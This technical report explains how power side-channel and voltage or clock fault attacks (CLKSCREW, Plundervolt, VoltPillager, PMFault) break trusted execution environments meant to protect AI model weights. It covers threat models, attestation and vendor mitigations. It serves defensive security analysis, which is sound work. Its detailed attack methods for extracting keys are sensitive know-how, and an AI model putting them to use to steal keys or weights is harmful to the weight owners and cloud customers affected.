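# Power side-channel attacks on trusted execution environments that protect AI model weights

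## Model weights, trusted execution environments and who might attack them

A power side-channel attack recovers secret data from the energy a processor uses while it works on that data. Attackers long needed the device on a bench with a probe attached. Processors now contain power sensors that software can read and voltage regulators that it can set. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (Le Gonidec, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2024) dates the first software-only attacks to 2015 for eavesdropping and 2017 for induced errors.

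Many of these attacks target trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are hardware-isolated areas of a machine that protect code and data from everything else on it, including the operating system. AI developers are interested in keeping model weights, the learned numbers of a neural network, in TEEs. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture (the order and layout of the calculations that use them) can run the model without training it or following any restrictions its developer placed on it.

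Published attacks on TEEs have mostly targeted cryptographic keys, which are between sixteen and a few hundred bytes long. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, so a technique that extracts keys may not be able to extract weights. Much depends on who is able to attempt the attack.

### Why the weights have to be decrypted

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) distinguishes between data at rest in storage, in transit over a network, and in use. It was published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Encryption protects data well in the first two states. A weight file can sit encrypted on a provider's disks for years, and cross the internet over an encrypted connection, without anyone along the way learning any of the weights.

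Weights are harder to protect while they are in use. Inference, which means running a trained model on an input, consists largely of matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies its weights by the previous layer's outputs and adds up the products. The multiplier circuit needs the actual weights and returns noise if given encrypted ones. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore treats full access to the unencrypted weights as necessary for the computation. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic directly on ciphertext, would in principle remove this requirement, but the paper describes it as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

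A server that answers requests all day therefore keeps unencrypted weights in memory all day. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that, without a TEE, anyone with enough privilege can read them. That includes whoever controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine), and anyone with physical access.

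A TEE is meant to close this gap. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment that provides assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the code that processes it. Outsiders include the host (the cloud provider's hypervisor, operating system, drivers and management tools), the provider's administrators and the owner of the building. The protection has to come from hardware because each layer of software can be compromised by the layer below it.

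The trusted computing base is the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. These components are called trusted because the protection depends on them, whether or not they are trustworthy. Designers want the base to be small because a flaw in any part of it could break the protection. Le Gonidec and colleagues note that the Linux kernel had over 27 million lines of source code in 2020 and nearly two thousand disclosed vulnerabilities, so a design that depends on the kernel is exposed to many possible flaws.

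### Two worlds, enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Arm introduced TrustZone in 2004, and it is now common in phones. It divides a system into a secure world and a normal world. The division covers memory, bus transactions, interrupts and peripherals as well as the processor, according to Arm's *SoC and CPU System-Wide Approach to Security*. Android and its apps run in the normal world, while a small separate operating system and a few sensitive applications run in the secure one. Both worlds use the same processor, and a component called the secure monitor controls access to the shared resources. The trusted computing base therefore includes the chip, the monitor and the secure operating system. TrustZone stops software attacks and attacks through debugging ports, but Yiu (2023), in *An introduction to physical security for microcontroller devices*, warns developers that it cannot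 address several other forms of attack. Someone shipping a model inside a handset, where the "host" is the customer's own phone, would rely on this kind of protection.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), from 2015, isolate only part of one application, in a TEE called an enclave. The operating system still sets up the enclave's memory and decides when the enclave runs, but it cannot read that memory, which the processor encrypts. Neela (2025), in *Side-Channel Security*, a lecture course at Graz University of Technology, describes a threat model in which the operating system may be malicious, only the processor is trusted, and side-channel attacks are out of scope. Whoever writes the enclave's code has to deal with side channels. Intel's position on physical attacks has changed. The original SGX was meant to resist attackers who read or altered the memory chips. Intel's later server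 design uses a lighter form of memory encryption, which two research teams attacked with an interposer (a device inserted on the memory bus). Intel replied that such attacks were outside the boundary of protection and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX are the main examples on x86 servers. This form suits AI best because developers don't have to rewrite a model server's drivers, libraries and framework to run in an enclave, but its trusted computing base is larger than an enclave's. In its SEV-SNP white paper, AMD (2020) trusts the chip, the security processor on it and the virtual machine itself. It treats the BIOS, hypervisor, device drivers, other virtual machines and plug-in devices as malicious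 and possibly conspiring. In earlier versions, AMD had assumed that the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable".

But AMD does not guarantee that the virtual machine will run at all, or claim to protect against interference with the memory bus during operation, fingerprinting (working out which program is running), or architectural side channels such as cache attacks, which it leaves to developers of sensitive code. Its table of nineteen threats has no row for power measurement or for control of voltage and clock speed. Intel TDX also excludes architectural side channels, which Bertani's *Confidential Computing* lists as out of scope for all four commercial designs it compares.

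A customer who reads only the general definition may expect more protection than the chip provides. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts bus monitoring among the "basic physical attacks" within scope, which is hard to reconcile with Intel's answer on interposers. The Consortium acknowledges that vendors differ on borderline cases. It also states that confidentiality in a TEE depends on the assumption that no exploitable side channel exists.

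### One weight file, from storage to inference

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud provider's machine without revealing the weights to the provider. The developer encrypts the weights and uploads them. The decryption key stays in a key management service, a server that releases keys only to requesters that satisfy a policy. The sequence below combines the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the attestation protocol of the Confidential Computing Consortium.

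1. The host starts the TEE and copies the encrypted file into it. The program inside is a generic loader with no secrets of its own, so all parties can audit its code. The platform measures the program, which means that it computes cryptographic hashes of the code and settings.
2. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the key service, using the host's network as a courier. The service sends a challenge, a fresh number that prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
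3. The loader generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements, the challenge and the temporary public key. This is attestation: a signed report by which hardware proves to a remote party what it is and which code and settings it runs.
4. The key service checks the signature, the challenge and the measurements against its list of acceptable values. If everything matches, it encrypts the file's key with the temporary public key and sends it back. This is key release. Only the loader has the private half, so the host carries a message it cannot open.
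5. The loader recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.
6. A user's input arrives, also encrypted. The loader decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the output. Where a GPU does the arithmetic, the weights must first cross to it, and the boundary has to extend around the GPU too.

A mistake at step 4 can expose the weights even if the other steps are done correctly. If the service still accepts the measurements of an old loader with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the flaw once the loader receives the key. If the service accepts a loader in debug mode, the host can read its memory. The key service must also run somewhere safe. Running it on the provider's infrastructure is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that the provider could then bypass the policy and decrypt the weights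 itself. The developer can instead run the service on its own machine or inside the TEE.

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, agrees that decryption should be cryptographically tied to attestation. However, it finds that mature software for this is lacking and that confidential computing alone is not enough to secure an entire system.

Even a run without errors leaves a physical trace, because from step 5 onwards the unencrypted weights pass through the processor's circuits on every request, and those circuits draw current. Steps 3 to 5 also use a few short keys, any of which might be more useful to an attacker than a long, noisy measurement of the weights.

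### Three adversaries

The least powerful attacker considered here is another customer who rents a virtual machine on the same hardware. This attacker runs programs with ordinary privileges and does not control the hypervisor, but shares caches, memory and a power supply with the victim.

Hostile or compromised host software is a much stronger attacker. It may be controlled by a dishonest provider, a rogue administrator or an intruder who has broken into the hypervisor, but the difference hardly matters to the weight owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that this attacker has complete control of every machine involved, except for the TEE itself. Le Gonidec and colleagues describe an attacker in the same position who silences other programs to reduce noise, calls the protected code thousands of times with the same key, and practises beforehand on a purchased copy of the device with physical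 probes attached. Host software also normally controls the processor's voltage, clock and power limits, without needing physical access.

An insider with physical access, such as a data centre technician, can open the case and attach a probe to a power line or put an interposer on the memory bus. The same person can fall into more than one category of attacker. For example, one attack on SEV-SNP required both administrator privileges and access to the motherboard. AMD announced no mitigation for it in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, saying that the published threat model excludes the attack.

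That position conflicts with what some people want TEEs for. RAND, the American research institute, has defined five security levels for model weights. The top two (SL4 and SL5) should withstand leading state-sponsored groups and the most capable nation-states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of the requirements, a TEE at those levels must protect against physical attacks, generate and store the weight encryption key inside itself, and run only audited and signed code. Because of the makers' current exclusions, their TEEs do not meet the first requirement.

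Most arguments about whether a power attack "matters in the cloud" confuse two threat models. Cloud providers have always had to defend themselves and their customers against other customers, so in their threat model the hypervisor is trusted and the virtual machines are not. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, describe the traditional Linux version, in which attackers are ordinary programs or outsiders who reach the kernel through the network or a limited set of hardware ports. The weight owner's threat model reverses these roles, because the virtual machine holds the weights and must be protected from the host.

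Whether a fix is adequate depends on whether the provider is treated as a guard or as a possible attacker. Suppose a provider restricts a processor's power meter to administrators. This stops other customers from reading the meter, but it doesn't protect the weight owner against the host, whose administrators can still read it. If the provider owns both the model and the machines, treating it as a guard covers much more of the problem, though intruders and insiders remain a threat.

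### Watching, breaking and signalling

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation from which an observer can infer secret data. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example from elliptic-curve cryptography, where a program multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number. For each 0 bit in the number, the program performs a doubling, and for each 1 bit, a doubling followed by an addition. If additions and doublings draw different amounts of power, an observer with a power meter can read the secret 1011 as double-add, double, double-add, double-add, even though the program is working correctly. Performing a dummy addition after every 0 would make the pattern uniform, but the program would do unnecessary work.

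In a fault attack, the attacker causes an error in the processor's computation and exploits it. For example, a phone checks an application's signature before loading it into the secure world. An attacker who disturbs the clock or voltage at the right moment can corrupt that check, so the phone accepts an application the attacker signed. Le Gonidec and colleagues report that researchers have done this to a TrustZone system. The attack fails if the error falls in the wrong place or crashes the device.

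In a covert channel, a program that already has the secret deliberately passes it to another program that should not receive it. For example, a corrupted library inside the TEE could work the processor hard to send a 1 and idle to send a 0, while a program outside measures the changes in clock speed. Auditing the loader's code is the natural defence, but it does little against a fault attack on code that isn't malicious.

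Le Gonidec and colleagues found covert channels through power management with speeds ranging from a few bits per second to several megabytes per second. At three bits per second, leaking a 256-bit key takes less than 90 seconds, but leaking a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take more than 80,000 years. At five megabytes per second, leaking the same model would take a little over two days.

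## How power management reaches across the security boundary

Power management works on whole processor cores and chips, while a TEE separates the programs that run on them. The same regulator supplies a core's voltage whether the core is running an enclave or a hostile operating system. Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS), which changes a processor's voltage and clock frequency while it runs, therefore affects both protected and unprotected code.

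### Voltage, frequency and the timing deadline

A digital circuit represents each bit as a voltage on a wire, high for 1 and low for 0. Wires and transistors have capacitance, so turning a 0 into a 1 means charging them from the power supply, and turning it back drains the charge away. The power that goes into this switching follows a simple rule:

switching power ∝ activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency

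Activity is the share of wires that change in an average clock cycle, and it depends on the program and its data. The chip's layout fixes the capacitance, so power management adjusts voltage and frequency. Voltage matters more because switching power is proportional to its square. If a processor drops from 1.0 to 0.9 V at constant frequency, its switching power falls by 19%, because 0.9² = 0.81.

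Lowering only the frequency doesn't change the switching energy a job uses, because at half the clock speed the processor draws half the switching power for twice as long. Lowering the voltage saves energy, but the frequency has to come down with it because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. Le Gonidec and colleagues describe the combined effect on power as cubic, so lowering both by 10% leaves 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 of the original power.

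The link between voltage and speed comes from a deadline inside the circuit. Small memory cells called flip-flops hold the inputs to a calculation. At each tick of the clock they release new values into the logic, and at the next tick another row of flip-flops captures the result. A flip-flop takes a moment to pass its value on after a tick (the register delay), and the arriving value must hold steady for a moment before the next one (the setup time). The logic has to fit into what remains:

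logic delay ≤ clock period − register delay − setup time

A 4 GHz processor has a clock period of 250 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second). If register delay and setup time take 50 ps together, the logic has 200 ps. If the slowest path takes 190 ps at the normal voltage, there are 10 ps to spare. Suppose someone then lowers the voltage without changing the clock, and the same path takes 210 ps. The flip-flop captures its input too early and may keep the value from the previous cycle. A bit that should have become 1 then stays 0, and the processor continues computing with the wrong value. Raising the clock frequency has the same effect. At the normal voltage, the logic and overhead need 240 ps, so any clock above about 4.17 GHz is too fast.

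To stay clear of the deadline, manufacturers define a set of operating points, each a pair of voltage and frequency at which the processor should work reliably. The Nexus 6 phone examined in *CLKscrew* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) has fifteen. The true limits differ from one chip to the next and shift with temperature and age, so the official points include a safety margin. Tang and colleagues measured this margin by raising the clock frequency at each voltage until the phone froze or restarted. The maximum stable frequency rose with voltage, so a frequency that is safe at a high voltage may cause errors at a low one. The phone's regulators enforced no limits on voltage or frequency, and separate caps on each would still have allowed unsafe combinations.

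The voltage margin also wastes energy. Le Gonidec and colleagues cite work in which running slightly below the official voltages improved efficiency by 11%. Device makers therefore have a reason to give software fine control over voltage, which attackers also want.

### Why power depends on data

Activity in the power formula depends partly on the values that the processor handles. Two simple measures approximate this effect. The Hamming weight of a number is how many of its bits are 1, so 1011 has a weight of three. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many bit positions differ. A register holding 0101 flips all four bits when it receives 1010 but none when it receives 0101 again, so it draws less power in the second case. Hamming weight equals Hamming distance from zero, which makes it a good model for circuits that reset to zero between operations.

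Ordinary processors' built-in energy meters can detect these differences. *Software-based Power Attacks*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology (Oberhuber, 2024), presents energy readings that shift with the Hamming weight of the number a processor multiplies by 8. The effect is small, and in *PLATYPUS*, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues (2021) could distinguish instructions and Hamming weights through the built-in meter only with enough statistical evaluation.

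Correlation power analysis is the usual way to recover a secret from such small differences. The attacker picks a step in which the device combines the secret with an input the attacker knows, and records a trace (one power measurement) for each of many inputs. The attacker then calculates how much power each run should have drawn for every possible value of the secret. The predictions for the correct value should fit the measurements best.

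In this invented example, a device combines a two-bit key with each input by XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. The attacker tries all four inputs. The column for each key guess lists the Hamming weight the result would have if that guess were right.

| Input | Measured power | Guess 00 | Guess 01 | Guess 10 | Guess 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 01 | 11.9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
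| 10 | 10.1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 10.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with power | | −0.22 | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.22 |

If the key is 10, the second input should use the most power and the third the least. This matches the measurements with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Guess 01 gives exactly the opposite pattern. An attacker who knows that more 1s use more power on this device can conclude that the key is 10.

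On a real processor, other activity masks most of the signal, and the correlation for the right guess may be far below 0.98. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so a correlation ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many traces. Testing the guesses still takes little computation because the attacker can guess the secret piece by piece. A 128-bit key for AES, the standard encryption cipher, has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, but testing its sixteen bytes separately takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Neural networks also combine fixed secret numbers with changing inputs, so the method could in principle recover weights, although a model has vastly more weights than a key has bytes.

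### Who controls the parts

DVFS needs several pieces of hardware and software to work together. Most of them answer to the host.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage regulator | Supplies a core, or a group of cores, with its voltage | Operating-system driver or processor firmware; on some servers also the board management controller |
| Clock generator | Multiplies a steady reference signal up to the clock frequency | Operating-system driver or processor firmware |
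| Power and energy sensors | Report consumption, from measurement or from a model | Processor firmware produces the readings; the host reads them |
| Operating-system governor | Estimates how much computing the workload needs and requests an operating point | Host administrator |
| Processor firmware | Enforces power and temperature limits, and on newer chips selects the operating point | Chip maker |
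| Board management controller | Lets staff manage a server remotely, even when its main processor is off | Data centre operator |

The Linux kernel documentation's *CPU Performance Scaling* describes three layers in the operating system's part of power management. A common core provides the infrastructure, governors estimate demand, and drivers control the hardware. On the Nexus 6, each core has its own clock but all cores share one voltage, and a kernel driver can change both. Anyone who controls the kernel can bypass the governor and use the driver's hardware access directly.

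The usual way to measure power on x86 processors is the Running Average Power Limit (RAPL) interface, which reports energy use and also sets power limits. Le Gonidec and colleagues put the time between readings at about one millisecond for ordinary programs and 50 microseconds for privileged ones. Even in 50 microseconds, a 4 GHz core runs 200,000 clock cycles, so a single reading combines the energy used by many instructions. Attackers have to compensate by repeating measurements or controlling when the protected code runs.

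A processor could in theory hide the energy readings while an enclave is active, but *OOPS!*, by Mishra, Arya and colleagues, explains that this would also hide them from every other program. SGX protection applies to the core running the enclave, while a single energy counter serves every core in the processor package. Intel TDX gives each confidential virtual machine its own copy of certain performance counters but not of the energy counters, so the host can read totals that include the protected machine's consumption.

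The board management controller is a small, separate computer on the server's motherboard, with its own firmware and network connection. Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, traced the wiring of a widely used Supermicro server board and found two ways to set the processor's voltage. The processor has its own link to the voltage regulator. A second link, the power management bus, connects the regulator to the management controller, and commands on that bus can override the processor's request. SGX attestation cannot check the controller's firmware, so a weight owner could receive a valid report about the enclave and still know nothing about a device that can set the enclave's voltage. Supermicro told Chen and Oswald that its next generation of boards filters these commands.

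### From software control to hardware control

In older systems, the operating system picks an operating point and a driver programs the regulators. Tang and colleagues thought in 2017 that DVFS could not move entirely into hardware, because the operating system has the best information about how busy the machine is. Chip makers have since moved much of the decision into hardware. On recent Intel processors, the operating system can set a range and a preference, and the processor's control logic picks the operating point within that range.

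Le Gonidec and colleagues report that a voltage change took about a millisecond on the systems targeted by the first software-controlled fault attacks, and they cite experimental on-chip regulators that need less than a microsecond. Some processors now also supply each core with a separate voltage. Faster and more local control saves energy because the processor can adjust to short bursts of work. It would also help an attacker who gained access to it, since a brief disturbance can disrupt a chosen operation on one core without affecting the attacker's own core.

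Managing power in hardware has mixed effects on security. If software can request only approved operating points, a hostile kernel loses its easiest way of causing errors. But the control logic reacts to power and temperature, and power depends on the data being processed, so the clock speed can reveal information about that data even if nobody outside the chip can set the voltage or read the power meter.

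### Three routes into the TEE

The most direct route is for the host to set the operating point. It pushes a core outside its safe range while the core is working for the TEE, so the timing condition fails and the protected program computes a wrong result. The attacker has to find a change in voltage or frequency that is large enough to cause an error but too small to crash the machine, and on some chips that range is very narrow.

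The host calls the protected code repeatedly with inputs it knows, records the energy use and applies correlation power analysis. It needs only a sensor with enough precision and a way to align the readings with the protected work. The attack is hard to notice because reading the sensor does not disturb the computation, and monitoring software reads the same sensors for legitimate reasons.

The attacker can also infer power from clock speed. Suppose a processor is running at its power limit at 3 GHz, and one secret value causes 1% more switching than another. Throttling, the automatic cut in frequency at a power, current or temperature limit, has to offset the extra 1%. If voltage and frequency fall together, power falls with the cube of frequency, so the average clock only needs to drop by about 0.33%, to 2.99 GHz. A one-second job then takes about 3.3 milliseconds longer, which the attacker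 can measure with an ordinary timer instead of a power sensor. A privileged attacker can make this easier by lowering the power limit so that throttling starts sooner.

Le Gonidec and colleagues also cover attacks through an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a customer can reconfigure. If the FPGA shares a power supply with the processor, an attacker can use it to measure or cause changes in the supply voltage, in place of the built-in sensors and regulators.

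### Whether this is the TEE's problem

Le Gonidec and colleagues argue that these attacks exploit a flaw in the TEE protection model rather than in any single component. TEEs are designed to protect code from an operating system that may be hostile, yet they leave that system in control of regulators and sensors that the protected code must share. Redesigning one hardware block would not change that. Tang and colleagues had similarly attributed their attack to the basic design of energy management rather than to a hardware or software bug. Chen and Oswald extend the point to whole server boards, where parts that are secure under their own threat models can be insecure in combination.

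According to Le Gonidec and colleagues, some TEE designers regard these attacks as exploiting hardware flaws, or consider the countermeasures unrelated to the TEE's own protection mechanisms. This position has some merit, because a TEE controls which software can read and write which memory but cannot stop a multiplier from drawing current. The people who design the isolation may also have no say over the voltage regulator that a phone or server maker installs beside the chip.

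The survey's classification of defences helps show where each side has a good argument. An attack requires access to the power management hardware, a physical effect that connects this hardware to the processor, and a program whose secrets are vulnerable to that effect. A defence has to remove at least one of these. The survey's criticism seems strongest when a hostile kernel can set the voltage, because the obvious remedy is to deny the kernel access, and controlling access is the central purpose of a TEE. After the first undervolting attacks, Intel did roughly this for SGX by disabling software voltage control and letting customers verify through attestation that it was off.

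Restricting access is a less convincing defense for clock speed, because any program can estimate the clock by timing its own work, without using a single interface that could be closed. Restricting who can change the power limit makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent throttling under a heavy workload. The remaining options are to change the processor so that its clock reveals less, or to write the protected program so that its power use reveals little about its secrets. Neither is a form of access control, so the designers have a better case for treating the problem as outside their responsibility.

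Vendors decide whether a power attack is in scope by which interface supplies the readings. Intel told Mishra and colleagues that attacks using the processor's own power readings are in scope for SGX and TDX, but those using readings taken through the board management controller are out of scope for this generation of products. Both sets of readings measure the energy use of the same processor package.

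## Causing errors by changing voltage and frequency

Attacks that change a processor's voltage or clock frequency to make it compute incorrectly are fault attacks, not side-channel attacks in the strict sense. This report includes them because they use the same power management controls as power side-channel attacks and can expose the cryptographic keys that protect model weights.

### CLKSCREW: overclocking a phone's secure world

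Tang and colleagues demonstrated CLKSCREW in 2017 on the Nexus 6, a phone whose voltage and frequency regulators enforced no limits. The attack requires a malicious driver in Android's kernel but no physical access to the phone.

The attack relies on each core having its own clock. The driver runs on one core while the TrustZone program runs on another. At the right moment, the driver briefly raises the second core's clock far above the safe speed, then restores it. While the clock is too fast, the second core's circuits miss their timing deadlines, which causes errors in the TrustZone program, but the attacker's core keeps computing correctly. If the driver slightly lowers the shared voltage first, the clock doesn't have to rise as far.

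Tang and colleagues first used this to steal an AES key. Their target program decrypted any data that the normal world sent it, using a key that never left TrustZone. AES works in ten rounds. If a fault changes one byte of the data entering the eighth round, the remaining rounds spread the error through the output in a way that depends on the key. An attacker who has the correct and faulty outputs for the same input can rule out every key that could not have produced both. This method, called differential fault analysis, cuts the 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys to about 2<sup>12</sup>. The attack needed 20 attempts on average to get a suitable fault, and then 12 minutes on a quad-core processor to produce a list of 3,650 candidate keys that included the right one.

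The program under attack was less realistic than the attack itself. Tang and colleagues had no access to a commercial AES program inside TrustZone, so they wrote a textbook version and loaded it through a known vulnerability in old firmware. They also made it output its intermediate results while they looked for settings that worked. The experiment shows that code outside TrustZone can cause faults inside it, but a product with hardened encryption code might have taken longer to break.

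Their other attack targeted the phone's code for checking application signatures, which uses a public modulus, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who could factor the modulus could forge signatures. Factoring a genuine modulus is infeasible, but a randomly altered one often has small factors. For example, the corrupted modulus that Tang and colleagues published is divisible by three.

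They therefore corrupted a few bytes of the modulus while the phone was reversing its byte order, and looked for corrupted versions that they could factor. They used the factors to compute a matching private key and sign their own application. The phone would accept this signature whenever the same corruption happened again.

The burst had to hit the byte reversal, which takes about 65,000 of the roughly 1.08 billion clock cycles needed to check the whole chain of certificates. To time it, the attackers watched which parts of the shared cache the TrustZone code was using. Of 6,000 attempts, 1,153 corrupted the modulus, producing 805 different values, 38 of which the attackers could factor. They chose one of the 38, which then reappeared about once every 65 attempts. When it did, the phone loaded the self-signed application.

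### From clock speed to voltage

VoltJockey, by Qiu and colleagues, showed that limiting the clock would not be enough. According to Le Gonidec and colleagues, it achieved both of CLKSCREW's results on the same family of phone processors by undervolting, or lowering the voltage below what the clock speed requires. Qiu and colleagues later extended the attack to Intel SGX. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, in *Plundervolt*, and Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, in *V0LTpwn*, also broke SGX by undervolting in 2019.

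SGX encrypts and authenticates an enclave's memory, so an enclave halts if someone flips bits in the memory chips. Undervolting gets past this protection because the error happens inside the processor, before the result reaches memory. The processor then encrypts and authenticates the wrong value as if it were correct.

Murdock and colleagues could cause errors in multiplication and the processor's built-in AES instructions, but not in addition, subtraction, shifts or bitwise logic. They suggest that multiplication is more vulnerable because multipliers have longer signal paths, which leave less time to spare before the clock deadline. *V0LTpwn* exploited vector operations, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once, and produced errors in ordinary programs, kernel code and enclaves. Keeping the other logical core on the victim's physical core busy made errors more likely by raising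 the temperature and the competition for resources.

Voltage changes much more slowly than clock speed. Murdock and colleagues measured a delay of 500,000 to a million clock cycles between requesting a lower voltage and getting it, and the delay varied from one attempt to the next. Because of this variation, an attacker cannot time the voltage drop to hit a window of 65,000 cycles. The attacker instead holds the voltage low for longer and relies on the multiplications failing while everything else keeps working.

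Causing an error by lowering the voltage usually takes many repetitions of the same operation. On one processor, a multiplication repeated a billion times failed at 130 millivolts (mV) below the normal voltage. With half a million repetitions, the first error came at 146 mV below normal. With 100,000, the machine crashed before any error appeared. A protected program that performs a sensitive multiplication only once is therefore hard to attack by lowering the voltage through software.

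Even imprecise faults can reveal an RSA key. To save time, many programs compute an RSA signature separately for each of the two secret primes and then combine the results. Suppose the primes are 5 and 11, so the public modulus is 55, and the correct signature is 47, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 11. If a fault in the computation for 5 changes the first remainder from 2 to 4, the combined signature becomes 14. The two signatures differ by 33, and the greatest common divisor of 33 and 55 is 11, one of the secret primes. The same calculation is quick for real keys with hundreds of digits, and a variant needs only the faulty signature.

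Murdock and colleagues at first failed to extract an RSA key from an enclave because the low voltage corrupted both halves of the signature computation. After they restored the normal voltage a third of the way through, they recovered the full 2,048-bit key from a single faulty signature. Extracting an AES key took a couple of minutes.

Murdock and colleagues also disturbed the SGX instruction that derives an enclave's keys from a secret built into the processor. A wrong key doesn't break SGX by itself, because attestation then fails. They suspect that wrong keys could reveal something about the processor's long-term secret, but left that analysis for future work.

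### Where the attacks failed

On AMD's Zen processors, researchers could not find a voltage that caused errors without crashing the machine. Le Gonidec and colleagues explain that software that can only change the voltage in steps of, say, 5 mV may be unable to hit a narrow unstable range. On two phone chips, the Exynos 5422 and Kirin 960, a published voltage attack only achieved denial of service.

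All nine SGX-capable processors that Murdock and colleagues tested were vulnerable, but these were Core models, which Intel sells for desktops and laptops. On the one Xeon they tried, the software interface had no apparent effect on the core voltage. That Xeon did not support SGX, so the original experiments provide little evidence about enclaves on servers.

Attacks also don't transfer easily between machines. Among three processors with the same model number, one stayed stable down to about 250 mV below normal, while the other two crashed at around 160 mV. The voltage needed also depends on temperature. One chip that failed reliably at 47°C needed another 20 mV of undervolting at 39°C. An attacker who practises on a purchased copy of the processor would have to adjust the attack for the real target, probably crashing it several times. Those crashes might expose an intruder, but a dishonest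 provider can crash its own servers as often as it likes.

Despite the failure on Zen, faults can still compromise AMD's confidential virtual machines. Chen and Oswald describe an undervolting attack on AMD SEV in which an attacker with access to the motherboard loaded custom firmware onto the security processor. The attacker extracted memory encryption keys and endorsement secrets, which are used to authenticate the chip during attestation, and after that no longer needed permanent physical access.

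### Locking the voltage

Murdock and colleagues reported their attack to Intel in June 2019. In December, Intel released updates that locked the voltage to its default settings (The Hacker News, 2019). Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) examined the two parts of this fix in detail in *VoltPillager*. A BIOS update from the computer's manufacturer disables software undervolting when the machine starts. A microcode update, which changes the processor's own low-level code, makes SGX attestation show whether software undervolting is disabled.

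Attestation is necessary because the host controls the BIOS and may not have installed the update. On two of the three machines that Chen and colleagues tested, the latest BIOS still allowed undervolting. The third, made by Intel, let the user switch undervolting off. Dell removed the feature altogether. If undervolting is still possible, Intel's attestation service responds that the machine needs configuration. A weight owner's key service has to refuse such machines, or the lock doesn't protect the weights. It also has to find out why a machine got this response, because other risky features, such as hyperthreading, can trigger it.

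Arm can't apply the same remedy on its own because other companies design and sell the chips. It recommends that they deny the kernel direct, independent control of clock and voltage, and that trusted firmware regularly check the requested operating points. Le Gonidec and colleagues found no public document confirming that Qualcomm, Samsung or other vendors had done this. The vendors that Tang and colleagues contacted reproduced the CLKSCREW fault within three weeks and started work on mitigations, so some phones may have undocumented protection. A developer who ships a model on phones can't assume they are protected without asking the chip maker.

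Intel's lock is simple and doesn't slow programs down, but it prevents some energy savings. Hardware or kernel limits that still allow safe undervolting would waste less energy. According to Chen and Oswald, attacks on Intel processors by software undervolting alone were considered no longer possible after Intel's update.

### Ways around the lock

VoltPillager bypasses the lock by changing the voltage in hardware. The processor sends voltage requests to a regulator on the motherboard over a small set of wires, and the messages carry no cryptographic proof of who sent them. Chen and colleagues attached a device costing about $30 to these wires and sent their own requests. The regulator lowered the voltage even though the software lock was still on.

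With software undervolting disabled, they recovered an RSA key from an SGX enclave. On another machine, they used the device to extract an AES key from an unmodified sample program for Microsoft's Open Enclave, a toolkit for writing enclaves. Getting a usable fault took less than 15 seconds, and computing the key took about two minutes.

Hardware control was also more precise. The device could disturb a multiplication within 1,680 repetitions, whereas Chen and colleagues report that software undervolting takes over 100,000. In one test, 53 of 60 attempts produced a fault, and three-quarters of these faults fell within 300 repetitions of the same point. They also discovered a previously unreported error, in which a write to memory arrived slightly late and the next instruction read the old value. A comparison could then treat two equal numbers as unequal, even though neither had changed permanently.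 This makes comparisons a possible target, including those that check whether access is allowed.

Intel replied that opening the case and tampering with the hardware were outside the SGX threat model, and that it would not address the issue further. Intel had never designed the update to stop physical attacks. But Chen and colleagues point out that many researchers treat SGX as protection against a malicious cloud operator, and that Microsoft advertises it as protection against insider threats. Weight owners worried about insiders with physical access therefore have to rely on locked rooms and trusted staff, which they hoped a TEE would make unnecessary.

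PMFault doesn't require opening the case, because it uses the power management bus on the server board. Chen and Oswald used management interfaces both to cause errors in server processors and to disable them permanently. An attacker who controls the management controller can reach this bus remotely. This is more worrying for cloud customers than VoltPillager because the host normally runs the management controller, and a compromised controller could give an outsider the same control over many servers at once. Intel's lock doesn't prevent this attack, because it only covers the processor's software interface.

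An attacker can lower the voltage by configuring an FPGA with circuits that draw a lot of power, then switching them on and off at the resonant frequency of the power supply network. The resulting voltage drops affect everything on the same die. Le Gonidec and colleagues report that such attacks have recovered AES keys from a program running on the neighbouring processor, with much better timing than attacks through DVFS. Such attacks have also made the processor skip instructions and corrupted data on its way from memory to the cache.

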